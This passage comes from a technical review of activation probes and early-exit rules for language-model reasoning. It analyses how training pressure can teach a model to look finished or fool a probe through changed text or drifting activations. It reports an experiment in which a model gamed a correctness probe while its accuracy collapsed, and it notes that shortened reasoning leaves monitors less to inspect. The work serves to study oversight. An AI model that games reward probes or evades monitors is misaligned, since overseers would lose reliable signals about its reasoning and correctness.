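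To test this, they applied two such rules to complete chains of thought from five models on five tests. One rule stops when the model's confidence in a forced answer exceeds 95%, and the other when three forced answers in a row agree. The answer where each rule would first have stopped was wrong in 44% of cases for confidence and 64% for agreement. Many of these questions were too hard for the models anyway, but full reasoning later reached the right answer after 42% of the wrong stops based on confidence and 55% of those based on agreement. Multiplying these averages suggests that about 19% and 35% of all first stops would have prevented a correction.

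Confidence rules perform better in practice than they did in the replay. In the same study, the published confidence rule from *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* reached 57.9% accuracy with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 58.0% for full reasoning. That rule checks only at turns in the reasoning, such as the word "wait", whereas the replay checked after every step. More checks give a rule more chances to stop wrongly, which may account for much of the difference.

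The evidence against stopping when answers agree is stronger. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026) tested 3,520 versions of this rule, and none met the paper's preset limits on accuracy loss and token use. In one example, a model that was repeatedly forced to answer gave the wrong answer, 37, ten times in a row and later reached the correct one, 46. A rule that required 12 matching answers saved 32% of the tokens, but about one in nine of its stops kept an answer that the model abandoned when it reasoned further. Of these 216 stops, 155 prevented a correction, 16 preserved a correct answer that the model would have lost, and 45 left one wrong answer in place of another.

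Mo and colleagues' explanation is that a model forced to answer has to write something even if it has not reached a conclusion, and it may write the same placeholder each time. When they forced answers from identical text using two different wordings, the answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning and 16% of the time in the final third. An answer that changes with the wording is unlikely to be a settled conclusion.

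How far this applies to activation probes depends on what they predict. An accurate probe trained on the correctness labels of Akgül and colleagues would reject a wrong placeholder, but it would accept a correct answer that the model has not checked. Scalena and colleagues' separate label for passing guesses is closer to what Min and colleagues ask for. No label removes the risk altogether. In the Python example from *Reasoning Theater*, a probe was 90% confident shortly before the model corrected itself.

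Min and colleagues address this problem by comparing each reasoning step with the one before it. Their system stops the reasoning only if a step mostly repeats earlier content and the forced answer is then confident and stable. It saved 26% of tokens on average while preserving accuracy. Without the repetition test, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 60.2% to 56.1%.

However, longer reasoning also carries risks. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* found that after gpt-oss-20b had reached a correct answer, its later attempts failed about 4% of the time on MATH-500 and about 13% of the time on GPQA-Diamond. Designers of a stopping rule therefore have to weigh the mistakes it prevents against the corrections it prevents.

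### Less text to inspect

Developers also read chains of thought, or have another model read them, to look for signs of misbehaviour. If early exit halves the reasoning, the model never generates the other half, so nobody can examine it. Developers lose this information even when the answer is correct.

*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* had a language model rate how well the remaining text supported correct answers, on a scale from 10 to 100. For gpt-oss-20b on GPQA-Diamond, the average rating was 85.2 with full reasoning, between 66 and 70 with three rules that do not read activations, and 25.3 with the retrained TERMINATOR. The effect varied greatly between models, and with Qwen3.5-9B on the same test, TERMINATOR's rating was 2.8 points higher than full reasoning's. These ratings measure the quality of an explanation, so they do not show how many cases of deception or cheating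 a monitor would miss.

After a forced stop, a model can also continue reasoning in its answer. A monitor that reads only the reasoning phase could miss this text, and the user still pays for the tokens. The same study searched answers for leftover reasoning markers and words such as "wait" and "hmm". It found them in nearly half of Qwen3.5-4B's answers after very early stops, but almost never in those of gpt-oss-20b. The word search can mistake ordinary phrasing for reasoning.

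The main counterargument is that the removed text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Scalena and colleagues found that after the commitment boundary, where the text has little effect on the answer, the model often still wrote as if it were in doubt. A reader who believed those doubts would misunderstand the model, so removing them could make the record more accurate. Shorter text can also be easier to follow. In Min and colleagues' ratings, their stopping method raised coherence from 41.5 to 57.5 and lowered completeness only from 67.6 to 64.8.

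This argument is strongest for text that repeats a settled answer, and weaker when the probe fires before the commitment boundary, because the missing text would have influenced the answer. Text that does not affect the answer can still be useful to a monitor, for example if it contains an admission of guessing or a plan for what to do next. Dong and colleagues recommend regularly running full reasoning on a labelled sample of requests to check how many answers early exit loses. Developers could also give those complete chains of thought to a text monitor and compare what it flags with what it flags in the shortened versions.

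## How control by a probe can become pressure on the model's activations

An exit rule shortens a chain of thought without changing the text before the cut, as long as the model's weights stay fixed. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* calls methods with this property prefix-preserving. But if a developer rewards models in training, or chooses which ones to keep, based partly on how their responses turn out under the exit rule, later versions may write different text before the cut or compute different activations on the same text. Rewarding or choosing models this way is a form of selection pressure, meaning any process that favours model versions with certain probe scores.

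### The objective with an exit rule

Let y be the chain of thought a model would write if nothing stopped it, and let s_θ(y, t) be the probe's score after t tokens, computed from the activations of a model with weights θ. With an exit threshold c, the exit time is

τ_θ(y) = the smallest t for which s_θ(y, t) ≥ c,

or the natural end of the reasoning if the score never reaches c. Suppose training gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and charges λ for every token of reasoning. It then maximises

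J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y) · R_θ(y), where R_θ(y) = a_θ(y, τ_θ(y)) − λ · τ_θ(y).

Here π_θ(y) is the probability that the model writes y, and a_θ(y, t) is the probability that it answers correctly when stopped after t tokens.

The weights affect the result both through the text the model writes, including its chain of thought and its answer after the stop, and through its activations. If two models were equally likely to write the same chain of thought, the system could still stop them at different points because their activations on that text differed.

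Researchers already optimise similar objectives without putting pressure on the model. *OS-Pruner* (2026) trains a stopping policy to continue only while the expected improvement in the answer justifies using more tokens. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) rewards a stop if the action chosen there matches a reference action, and gives smaller rewards for later stops. Both keep the language model fixed and train only the component that decides when to stop. Pressure on activations can arise if the language model is also trained, because it can then adapt to the stopping rule.

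### When looking finished pays

If λ = 0.0001, using 1,000 more tokens lowers the reward by as much as losing 10 percentage points of accuracy. One way of reasoning takes 4,000 tokens and gives the right answer 80% of the time, for an average reward of 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. Another triggers the exit after 1,000 tokens and is right 65% of the time, for an average reward of 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55. Training favours the second, although it is less accurate.

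A model can trigger an early exit by finding a shorter route to the answer, which is what the developer wants. It can also trigger one by appearing to have finished reasoning when it hasn't. For example, Nagle and colleagues' classifier predicts whether the final answer has appeared, so a guess worded like a conclusion might trigger it. The reward in the formula depends only on correctness and the number of tokens, so it does not distinguish between these two ways of exiting early.

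The pressure reverses when the token penalty λ is small. In the example, the extra 3,000 tokens add 15 percentage points of accuracy, or 0.00005 per token, so longer reasoning gets a higher average reward when λ is below that value. At λ = 0.00002, the average reward is 0.72 for the long version and 0.63 for the short one. Training then favours text and activations that keep the probe's score below the threshold, so the model looks unfinished. This can happen even without a token penalty, because the exit rule lowers accuracy by ending reasoning early. One training run can also push the model to look finished on easy questions and unfinished on hard ones.

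If the penalty covers only reasoning tokens, the model has another incentive to look finished, because it can then continue working in its answer without penalty. Penalizing tokens across the whole response would remove this incentive.

Experiments with ordinary length penalties, which involve no probe, show that cutting tokens can lower accuracy but doesn't have to. In *Step-GRPO*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with and without such a penalty. The penalty reduced token use from 90% to 53% of the original model's and lowered average accuracy on six tests from 80.9% to 78.4%. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) concentrated the penalty on steps that did little to raise the probability of the correct answer. A 1.5-billion-parameter model then used 64% fewer tokens, and its accuracy rose from 47.7% to 53.4%.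 A fall in token use is therefore not by itself evidence that a model has learned to mislead an exit rule.

### Text-level evasion and representation drift

A model can mislead a probe through its text or its activations. In text-level evasion, it writes things that the probe already misjudged before training. Wong and colleagues call this semantic evasion and look for it by running the probe on the original model's activations as that model processes the new text. If the score is still wrong, the new text can explain the error without changes in the trained model's activations.

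Representation drift is the change in probe score on the same text when the activations come from the trained model instead of the original one:

D(y, t) = s_θ(y, t) − s_0(y, t),

where s_0 is the score computed with the original weights. In the toy example from the first section, the activation (0.8, −1.2, 1.0) gave a score of 0.71. Suppose that after training, the same text produces (1.18, −1.07, 1.23). The probe's score is now 0.85, a drift of +0.14, and a system with an exit threshold of 0.85 stops the model without any change in what it wrote. Positive drift brings an exit forward and negative drift delays it. For a probe that detects deception, the concern is negative drift, because it hides cases the probe would have flagged.

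A developer can separate the effect of changed text from the effect of drift in the activations by running the trained model's text through both the trained model and the original, then scoring each set of activations with the same probe. Suppose the average score was 0.40 before training and is 0.75 afterwards, and the original model's activations on the new text score 0.60. The change in text then accounts for 0.20 of the increase, and drift accounts for the other 0.15.

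The probe may still be accurate even if scores on new text rise and drift occurs. Scores also rise if the trained model reaches correct answers sooner, and drift can occur because the trained model can now answer at a point where the original could not. Researchers can check by forcing the trained model to answer partway through its reasoning. If its forced answers are right as often as the original model's were at each score, the probe is still accurate despite the drift.

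Drift in this sense applies only to exit rules that read activations. A model could mislead a text-only detector only by changing the text it writes.

### What an ordinary policy gradient rewards

A small change in the weights changes the objective in two ways:

change in J = Σ_y (change in π_θ(y)) · R_θ(y) + Σ_y π_θ(y) · (change in R_θ(y)).

The first sum covers text that becomes more or less likely while its reward stays the same. The second covers text that earns a different reward because the probe stops it at a different point. (The answer is also text, so changes in its probability belong with the first sum.)

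An ordinary policy gradient, including GRPO, follows only the first sum, because it treats the reward of each sampled response as a fixed number. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a LessWrong essay, argues that when probe scores enter the reward, the gradient passes through the probabilities of the sampled tokens and not through the probe. The same reasoning applies to an exit time, which the system also computes outside the gradient.

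For example, suppose λ = 0.0001 and a group contains two correct responses, of 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, and two wrong responses of the same lengths. The correct responses receive rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, and the wrong ones receive −0.1 and −0.4. GRPO normalises these rewards within the group to about +1.25, +0.67, −0.67 and −1.25. Training therefore reinforces the short correct response almost twice as strongly as the long one.

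Now suppose drift makes the probe stop all four responses 500 tokens earlier without changing their answers. Each reward and the average rise by 0.05, so the differences between them stay the same. The update therefore does not reinforce the drift, even though the drift reduced token use.

A commenter on another LessWrong essay, *No, detached linear probes won't save us*, gives a more general example. One can rotate the directions that carry information in a model's activations and adjust the weights that read from and write to them, so that the model gives every text the same probability as before. A probe could give the two versions very different scores. But a policy gradient has no component in the direction of such a change, because the change does not affect those probabilities.

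### How activations could still shift

These arguments rule out a direct reward for different activations on the same text, but the activations may still change. The following mechanism is inferred from how the training works, not from experiments on exit probes.

The same weights produce both text and activations. An update that makes one response more likely changes weights in many layers, which also changes the activations on other text. Some of those changes will raise the probe's score and others will lower it. Training on correctness alone can cause this drift, without any pressure from the probe.

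An exit rule can then favour text on which the drift has raised the probe's score. Suppose earlier updates have raised the score after the words "So the answer is". Responses that contain these words now exit sooner and get more reward than others in their group, so training makes them more likely. Further updates on these responses may increase the drift or reverse it. The exit rule rewards text for which the trained model's current activations produce a high score, but it does not reward the activations themselves.

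*No, detached linear probes won't save us* makes the stronger claim that activations are part of the policy, and that reinforcement learning will eventually find whatever earns reward without detection, even if the probe misses only one deceptive response in 10,000. The argument is persuasive for text-level evasion, because training can reinforce a single sampled response that the probe misjudges. It is less persuasive for drift that affects all responses equally, because such drift gives no response an advantage over the others.

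Wong and colleagues measured drift in models that received an ordinary reward penalty from a probe that detects cheating. Exit probes could plausibly cause similar drift, but its size could be very different.

### Five routes by strength

A probe used for control can influence training in at least five ways. The table ranks them by how directly they favour particular activations. The ranking is a judgement based on the mechanisms, and a large penalty per token or very long training could make a lower-ranked one matter more than a higher-ranked one.

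| Route | What the probe's score determines | Does training favour different activations on the same text? |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiating through the probe | The gradient itself | Yes, at every update |
| Probe score as reward | How strongly training reinforces a response | Only as a by-product |
| Exits switched on during training samples | Where a response ends, and so what it earns | Only as a by-product |
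| Fine-tuning on truncated reasoning | Which text the model imitates | Only as a by-product, with no feedback from the new activations |
| Choosing between versions by token savings | Which finished version the developer keeps | Yes, but only among the versions available |

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda distinguishes differentiating through a probe from adding the probe's score to the reward, because differentiating gives the model strong gradient signals about how to break the probe. For the linear probe, the gradient of the score with respect to the activation is s(1 − s)·w, which points along the probe's weights. The shift from 0.71 to 0.85 in the toy example came from a step in this direction.

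A hard exit threshold has no useful gradient, since a tiny change in score usually leaves the exit time unchanged. But a developer can make the exit probabilistic. In *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents*, the probability of first stopping at checkpoint t is

q_t = p_t · (1 − p_0) · (1 − p_1) · … · (1 − p_{t−1}),

where p_t is the chance of stopping at t if the model has not stopped before. The method differentiates through q_t and updates only the stopping component. If a developer also unfroze the language model, the same gradient would reach its activations.

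**Probe score as reward.** When the probe's score is used as a reward, every difference in score can affect the reward. An exit rule with a threshold of 0.85 uses less information because it treats scores of 0.10 and 0.80 alike. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford course project, provides evidence for ranking routes by the probe's influence. A correctness probe helped choose among finished answers, but accuracy collapsed when its score became the reward. These training experiments used one small model on arithmetic puzzles and did not include exits.

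They also tested a milder use of the probe, generating eight responses and training only on the four it scored highest. This selection was enough to reduce the average number of answers the model gave per response from 1.83 to 0.91, with no significant change in accuracy.

In **fine-tuning on truncated reasoning**, the developer first runs the exit rule and then trains a model to imitate the shortened chains of thought. The cuts are fixed before training starts, so the model cannot gain by changing its activations. If the developer repeats the cycle with each new version, feedback returns because each version's activations affect the cuts used to train the next.

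Models can learn a good deal from where a stopping system cuts their reasoning. Min and colleagues fine-tuned models on reasoning that their stopping system had shortened, then ran the models without the system. These models were 12.8 percentage points more accurate than models fine-tuned on reasoning cut by a fixed rule.

Models can also learn mistakes when they are trained on when to stop reasoning. *Settle* (2026) trains a model directly on when to write the marker that closes its reasoning. One set of labels marks a point as a place to stop only if the answer there is correct and stable. Another set requires only that the answer match the model's final answer, so it also marked 689 positions where the answer was consistently wrong. A probe that predicts whether an answer is final could pass on the same kind of error.

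A method that ranks low for pressure on activations can still reduce accuracy. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on correct chains that a confidence rule had shortened, accuracy fell from 79.9% to 72.6%. The 1.7-billion-parameter version wrote more than twice as many tokens on GPQA as it had before fine-tuning.

**Choosing between versions.** A developer who compares finished versions by their token savings measures the whole objective J, including the part that a policy gradient ignores. The developer may therefore choose a version that saves tokens only because its activations have drifted. But the choice is limited to existing versions, and picking one of eight supplies at most three bits of information, while a training run supplies many thousands of rewards.

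*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* uses a test of French to explain how selecting differs from training. Selecting is like asking passers-by to translate a phrase until one succeeds, and that person probably speaks French. Training is like advertising a £1,000,000 prize for the translation, which will lead a passer-by to look it up. The result of selection still depends on the candidates. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are twice as likely as the others to pass a test, only about 2% of the models that pass are aligned. Likewise, if most candidate versions have drifted towards early exits, choosing between them by token savings will probably select one that has drifted.

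### The nearest experiments

No published study appears to have trained a language model with reinforcement learning while using a probe on its activations to end its reasoning, so the evidence for this exact case is indirect.

The closest training study is by Chen and colleagues, who kept exits active in every training sample but used the model's confidence instead of a probe. At words such as "wait", the system made the model give a trial answer and ended the reasoning if confidence exceeded 0.95. (Their formula defines confidence as an average log-probability, which cannot be above 0, so they presumably applied the threshold to the corresponding probability.) The reward favoured correct responses with fewer reasoning steps. After training, Qwen3-8B used 32% fewer tokens with the exit system turned off, and its accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.1%.

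To see what the exits contributed, they also trained the model with the same kind of reward but no exits. Accuracy averaged 74.1% across three tests, compared with 76.5% with exits. Most of this gap comes from AIME 2024, where the difference is two questions out of 30, so the benefit of the exits is uncertain.

The result applies only partly to probes. In this set-up, the trial answer becomes part of the response that training reinforces. Making a rewarded answer more likely also raises the confidence that triggers the exit, so the policy gradient acts directly on the exit signal, which it would not do with a probe. The reward also counts steps by the same words that trigger a check, so a model could get more reward and face fewer checks by avoiding "wait". A model could also change its wording to avoid checks by a probe that reads only at such words.

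Training can also reward early answers without letting the model influence where its reasoning is cut. *S-GRPO* (2025) cuts a chain of thought at several positions, forces an answer at each, and gives correct answers more reward the earlier they come and wrong answers none. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) edits training samples at the point where a verified answer first appears and trains against the text that followed. Neither method uses a probe to choose the cut, so neither rewards the model for appearing finished to a probe.

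*Prune as You Generate* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses activations during reinforcement learning. After 512 tokens, a small classifier predicts whether each of 16 responses will be correct, and the system discards about half of them. Training was 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast, and average accuracy rose by 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points. The discarded responses do not enter training, and the system aims for an even mix of right and wrong responses among the rest, so a high score is not always an advantage and the pressure has no fixed direction. The researchers also kept retraining the classifier and recalibrating its scores because the scale may shift during training, a correction that an exit probe with a fixed threshold would lack.

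Two other designs use probes or learned exits, but not to end the reasoning. In *Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026), a probe predicts how often the model will solve a question and helps decide how many responses to sample. It reads a frozen copy of the original model before any response exists, so neither new text nor drift can affect the activations it reads. *A transformer architecture alteration to incentivise externalised reasoning* (2026) applies reinforcement learning with learned exits active, and the model learned to use less computation. Each of those exits skips the remaining layers for a single token.

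Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one model under three conditions. In the first, reasoning ends when a probe reading the model being trained reaches its threshold. In the second, the same probe reads a frozen copy of the model instead. In the third, reasoning ends at random positions, with the same average length. If drift towards the threshold were larger in the first condition than in the other two, the likely cause would be that the probe reads the trained model's own activations.

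## Experiments in which a probe's score rewards the model

Rewarding a model for a probe's score puts more optimization pressure on the probe than using the score in an exit rule. In one experiment with this kind of reward, a small model's accuracy collapsed while the probe's score rose almost to its maximum. In another, a larger model instead learned to make fewer false claims and to correct more of those it made.

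### A correctness probe on arithmetic puzzles

Yeung and Ramaswamy trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, an Alibaba model with half a billion parameters, on a puzzle called Countdown. Each puzzle gives three or four small numbers and a target, and the model must write an equation that reaches the target using each number exactly once. A short program scores the equation 1 if it is correct, 0.1 if it is well formed but wrong, and 0 otherwise. Training with this score as the reward raised the model's accuracy from 29% to 55% in 100 steps.

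They then trained a linear probe on the activation at the marker that closes the reasoning, to predict whether the model's next answer would be right. On new puzzles, the probe scored a randomly chosen right response higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 98% of the time. Exit probes such as those of Zhang and colleagues predict much the same thing.

The probe was useful as long as it did not affect training. When the model wrote 16 responses to each puzzle and the probe picked one, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 67.0%. Sampling until a response scored above 0.95 gave 67.5% accuracy with an average of 6.3 responses per puzzle. When the system answered only if the score was above 0.86, it answered about half the puzzles and got 98% of those right.

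The next experiment used the probe's score as the entire reward and only logged the checker's results. Run A started from the model already trained with the checker, and run B started from the model before that training.

| Training step | Run A: probe | Run A: checker | Run B: probe | Run B: checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
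| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

In run A, the checker's score held steady for about 20 steps and then fell, as Goodhart's law predicts. In run B, it fell from the start. In a separate test after the runs, the model's first answer was correct 23.6% of the time for run A, down from 55.0%, and 7.3% for run B, down from 29.0%.

The probe was trained on responses in which a structured, step-by-step style often went with a correct answer. To see whether training had exploited this, Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven features of that style in each response. In the model trained with the checker, 15% of responses had at least three of the features, and the correlation between the count and correctness was 0.32. After run B, every response had at least three, and the correlation was 0.03. The style no longer indicated whether the arithmetic was right, but the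 probe still gave high scores.

The model seems to have evaded the probe by changing its text, although changes in its activations (representation drift) may have contributed. The probe read a copy of the model, but the researchers replaced that copy with the latest version in every round, so drift could also raise the score. They did not run the new text through the original model, which would have separated the two effects.

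They offer one piece of evidence that the activations changed. While the model was generating an answer, they added the probe's weight vector to its activations at three strengths, and compared the effect on accuracy with that of adding a random vector. Before run A, accuracy with the probe's vector was between 7 percentage points lower and 2 points higher than with the random one. After run A, the differences at the three strengths were +4, +8 and −5 points. They conclude that training had given the probe's vector some control over the answers. But each test used only about 100 partial responses, so a difference of 8 points could easily be due to chance.

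The study's small scale limits what it can show about exit probes. The collapse comes from one run at each starting point, with a very small model and one kind of puzzle. The replication with a 1.5-billion-parameter model tested only reading the probe; picking the best of 16 responses added 8.6 points.

### Rewards that keep the checker

Yeung and Ramaswamy also used the probe and the checker together in training. In one design, they multiplied the two scores. A correct response with a probe score of 0.6 earns 0.6, while a wrong one earns at most 0.1, even with a perfect probe score. Among correct responses, those with higher probe scores still earn more. Accuracy was 61.1% after 100 steps, compared with 58.3% for the checker alone, but the difference was not significant when they counted one response per puzzle.

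The milder design described earlier, which trained only on the responses the probe scored highest, also avoided a collapse. In both designs, the checker still determined which answers earned a full reward.

A further design, which they worked out only in theory, uses the probe to calculate the baseline that training subtracts from each reward. For response i in a group of G responses to the same puzzle,

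A_i = r_i − (1 / (G − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} v_j.

Here r_i is the checker's reward for response i, v_j is the probe's score for another response, and A_i determines how strongly training reinforces response i. If a correct response earns 1 and the others have an average probe score of 0.6, its A_i is 0.4. That average does not depend on response i, so subtracting it does not change the direction of training on average. The model also cannot raise A_i by getting a higher probe score for response i.

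Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, tested a design of this kind on Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They sampled two responses per question and used the activations from each to calculate the other's baseline. With equal computation, their method outperformed DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, on a mixture of six kinds of task. They retrained the probe at every step, which kept its estimates useful as the model changed. An exit probe with fixed weights would not have this protection.

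Han, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think*, added a probe's score directly to the training signal, with a weight β, and kept the checker as well. The probe, a network with 46 million parameters, reads the activations of the model being trained and how strongly each token draws on the others. They periodically retrained it on new responses. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base and GRPO, adding the score at β = 0.3 raised average accuracy from 33.4% to 34.8%. At β = 0.5, results on three tests were about the same as without the probe, so the larger weight removed the benefit but did not cause a collapse.

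*Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) uses the probe most similar to those used for early exit. The probe predicts whether the model has already reached the correct answer, and its labels come from forced answers, as in LYNX. Parekh and Goyal used it to discourage models from continuing after that point. If the probe's average score over a correct response was above a threshold, they set the response's reward to zero. The probe read an unchanged copy of the original model, a set-up known as a frozen reader.

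On programming problems, the share of responses that the probe flagged fell from 26.7% to 7.6%. A language model that did not see the probe's scores judged 49% of responses free of unnecessary reasoning before the change and 73% afterward. The reasoning became only 4% shorter. The final model solved 24 of 131 problems, compared with 28 without the filter, but this difference may be noise because there was only one training run per condition. Accuracy was the same or higher on the other three kinds of task.

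Parekh and Goyal also tested whether the probe could still detect unnecessary reasoning, using new labels from forced answers. The probe separated necessary from unnecessary reasoning perfectly before, during and after training, which suggests that the models had changed their behaviour rather than learned to evade the probe. However, the probe had not been perfect on held-out data before training, so the examples in this test may have been unusually easy. Parekh and Goyal's method rewards a low score, which a model can get by stopping once it has the answer, whereas early exit with a token penalty can reward a high score before the model has the answer.

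### Probes that reward corrected claims

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from Goodfire, reports the main successful case. The researchers trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, to deal with its own hallucinations (false claims presented as fact). They used about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers in areas such as medicine, law and history. No short program can check such answers, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro search the web to label claims, and trained probes to predict its labels.

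The system uses two pairs of probes. The first pair finds factual claims in an answer and estimates which are false. When a claim's score reaches 0.7, the system asks the model, in a separate context, whether to keep the claim, retract it or correct it. The model writes a short passage to carry out its choice. The second pair of probes judges whether a retraction or correction resolves the error, and these scores supply the reward. (The effect of training on the first pair belongs to the question of whether pressure on one monitor weakens others.)

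During training, the reward probes were applied to the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new passages. (Parekh and Goyal say the probes were applied to the changing model, but Prasad and colleagues state that they were not.) The trained model could therefore raise its reward by writing different text, but not by changing its activations on the same text.

The probe's score was only part of the reward. Illegible or badly formatted passages received −0.2. Passages that were vague or did not carry out the action the model had chosen received 0. Gemma itself made these judgements from the text. For the remaining passages, the researchers limited the probe's score to between 0.1 and 0.95, so raising it above 0.95 did not increase the reward. They also reduced the reward for retractions, which are easier to write than corrections, and adjusted it during training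 to keep retractions and corrections at a ratio of about 40 to 60.

After 360 steps, the complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. The average numbers per answer show where the reduction came from:

- **The trained model itself:** The original model made about 17.5 false claims per answer, and the trained model made about 15.8 without any help from the probes. This accounts for 10 percentage points.
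- **Inserted corrections:** When the system inserted the model's corrections and retractions into the answer as it was being written, the model made fewer false claims afterwards, and the total fell to about 9.6. This accounts for 35 points.
- **Resolved errors:** The inserted passages resolved about 3.1 of the remaining false claims, but withdrew or changed about 0.9 correct ones. The net improvement accounts for 13 points.

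Much of this reduction did not require reinforcement learning, since the original model achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same probes and inserted passages. The 58% reduction also relies on writing 32 versions of each passage and using the reward probes to help choose the best. With a single version, the trained system achieved about 57%, so training added roughly 26 points.

Training also led the model to give up almost all the correct claims that the probes had wrongly flagged. Before training, it kept between 29% and 44% of them. The change happened because keeping a claim earned no reward, even when the claim was true. More accurate reward probes would not have solved this problem, because it came from how the researchers used the scores.

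Other tests found little sign that the model had earned its reward by becoming evasive. It made about 63 factual claims per answer, as before, and Gemini preferred its answers to the original model's in 50.9% of comparisons. Results on standard benchmarks were mostly unchanged, although accuracy on MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. Gemini also produced the labels used to train the probes, so the evaluation was not fully independent. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

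Prasad and colleagues also tested whether the reward probes worked on the trained model's own activations. They used the probes to choose among the same 32 passages, based on activations from either the trained model or the original. The chosen passages resolved 55.3% of the detected false claims with the trained model and 55.5% with the original. The activations had therefore drifted little in ways that affected the ranking.

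The check is less reassuring for an exit rule. If every score rose by the same amount, the ranking would not change, but an exit rule would stop the model earlier. The frozen reader also removed any reward for drift in the trained model's activations, so the test does not show how much drift would occur without a frozen reader.

### Why the outcomes differed

The two experiments differ in almost every respect.

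| | Yeung and Ramaswamy, probe-only reward | Prasad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.5 billion parameters | 12 billion parameters |
| Task | Arithmetic puzzles | Correcting false claims |
| Activations the probe reads | Recent copy of the model in training | Unchanged original model |
| Other parts of the reward | None | Judgements of the text, format rules, limits on the score |
| Weight of the KL penalty | 0.001 | 0.02 |
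| Training steps | 100 | 360 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
| Result | Accuracy collapsed | Hallucinations fell |

Only the explanation based on the reward has been tested directly. From the same starting point as run B, Yeung and Ramaswamy obtained 61.1% accuracy when they multiplied the probe's score by the checker's, compared with 7.3% with the probe alone. An independent check of the answer was therefore enough to prevent the collapse. The extra terms in the hallucination study assessed whether a passage was clear and specific, not whether it was true. Training still worked there, even though the probes were the only part of the reward that tracked truth. Prasad and colleagues did not run their method without the extra terms, so it is unknown what those terms contributed.

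The probes in *Features as Rewards* strongly influenced training and still improved the model. This also complicates Yeung and Ramaswamy's conclusion that a probe does less harm the less it influences training, although that conclusion fits their own experiments.

Prasad and colleagues credit the frozen reader, together with the constraints on the text, for making the desired behaviour easier to learn than evasion. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly by training a second model with the probes reading its changing activations. A frozen reader also does not protect against text that the probe already misjudges. Such text seems to have been the main cause of the collapse on the arithmetic puzzles, so freezing the reader might not have prevented it. A frozen reader is not always necessary either, since Han and colleagues improved accuracy while reading the changing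 model, with a checker in the reward and regular retraining.

The task may matter because it determines what a probe can learn. The Countdown probe was trained on responses to a few hundred puzzles, in which style was a useful clue to correctness. The reward probes for hallucinations were trained on about 628,000 labelled passages, including attempted corrections, 73% of which Gemini had marked as failing to address the error. Many of these failed corrections presumably sounded like successful ones, so a probe could not have relied on style alone. Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest training probes on right and wrong solutions written in the same style, but they did not try it.

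The amount of training cannot explain the contrast by itself. The successful study used more steps, each covering 32,768 passages, but its learning rate was ten times lower and its KL penalty had twenty times the weight. The amount of training clearly mattered within run A, where using the probe's score as a reward was harmless at step 20 and damaging by step 60. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further optimisation could also lead their model to evade the probes. They stopped at 360 steps, while the share of errors the model corrected was still rising.

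For early exit, the most relevant of these differences is probably whether the reward includes a correctness check. If training rewards correct answers and uses the probe only to stop the reasoning, the model cannot earn the correctness reward for a wrong answer by triggering the exit. This resembles a reward that multiplies the checker's score by the probe's. The protection weakens when the penalty on tokens is large, as in the earlier example of a model that gains by looking finished.

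### Shaping activations to improve reasoning

Training can also change activations deliberately, without a probe. *Right Makes Might* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's activations across different correct responses to the same mathematics problem, at the last token before the marker that introduces the final answer. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.84, where 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction. The activations still differed with the reasoning that led to the answer, even though the answer was the same each time.

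Their method, Hidden-Align, trains the model to make these activations more alike:

L = L_RL + λ · (1 − average of cos(h_i, h_j)).

L_RL is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, and h_i and h_j are last-layer activations from two correct responses to the same problem. The gradient of the second term passes through the activations, as a gradient does when a developer differentiates through a probe.

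With λ = 0.001, Hidden-Align raised average accuracy on eight mathematics tests by 3.8, 6.2 and 5.4 percentage points over DAPO alone for Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 14 billion parameters. On four of the tests, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 49.7% with Hidden-Align and 41.7% without it. When Wang and colleagues pulled all responses together, right or wrong, the average was 42.6%. Raising λ to 0.005 reduced the average to 40.4%, and raising it to 0.01 made training unstable. They report results from each method's best checkpoint because accuracy declined later in training with or without Hidden-Align.

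These gains show that a large change in activations is not necessarily a sign of evasion, but the change could still disrupt an exit probe. Zhang and colleagues' probes read the last layer near a stated answer, close to where Hidden-Align acts. Making correct responses more alike might make them easier to identify with such a probe, or it might shift the probe's scores so that the old exit threshold no longer fits. Wang and colleagues did not test any probes on their trained models, so a developer who combined the two methods would have to recheck the probe's accuracy and calibration after training.

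## Experiments in which a probe's score penalises the model

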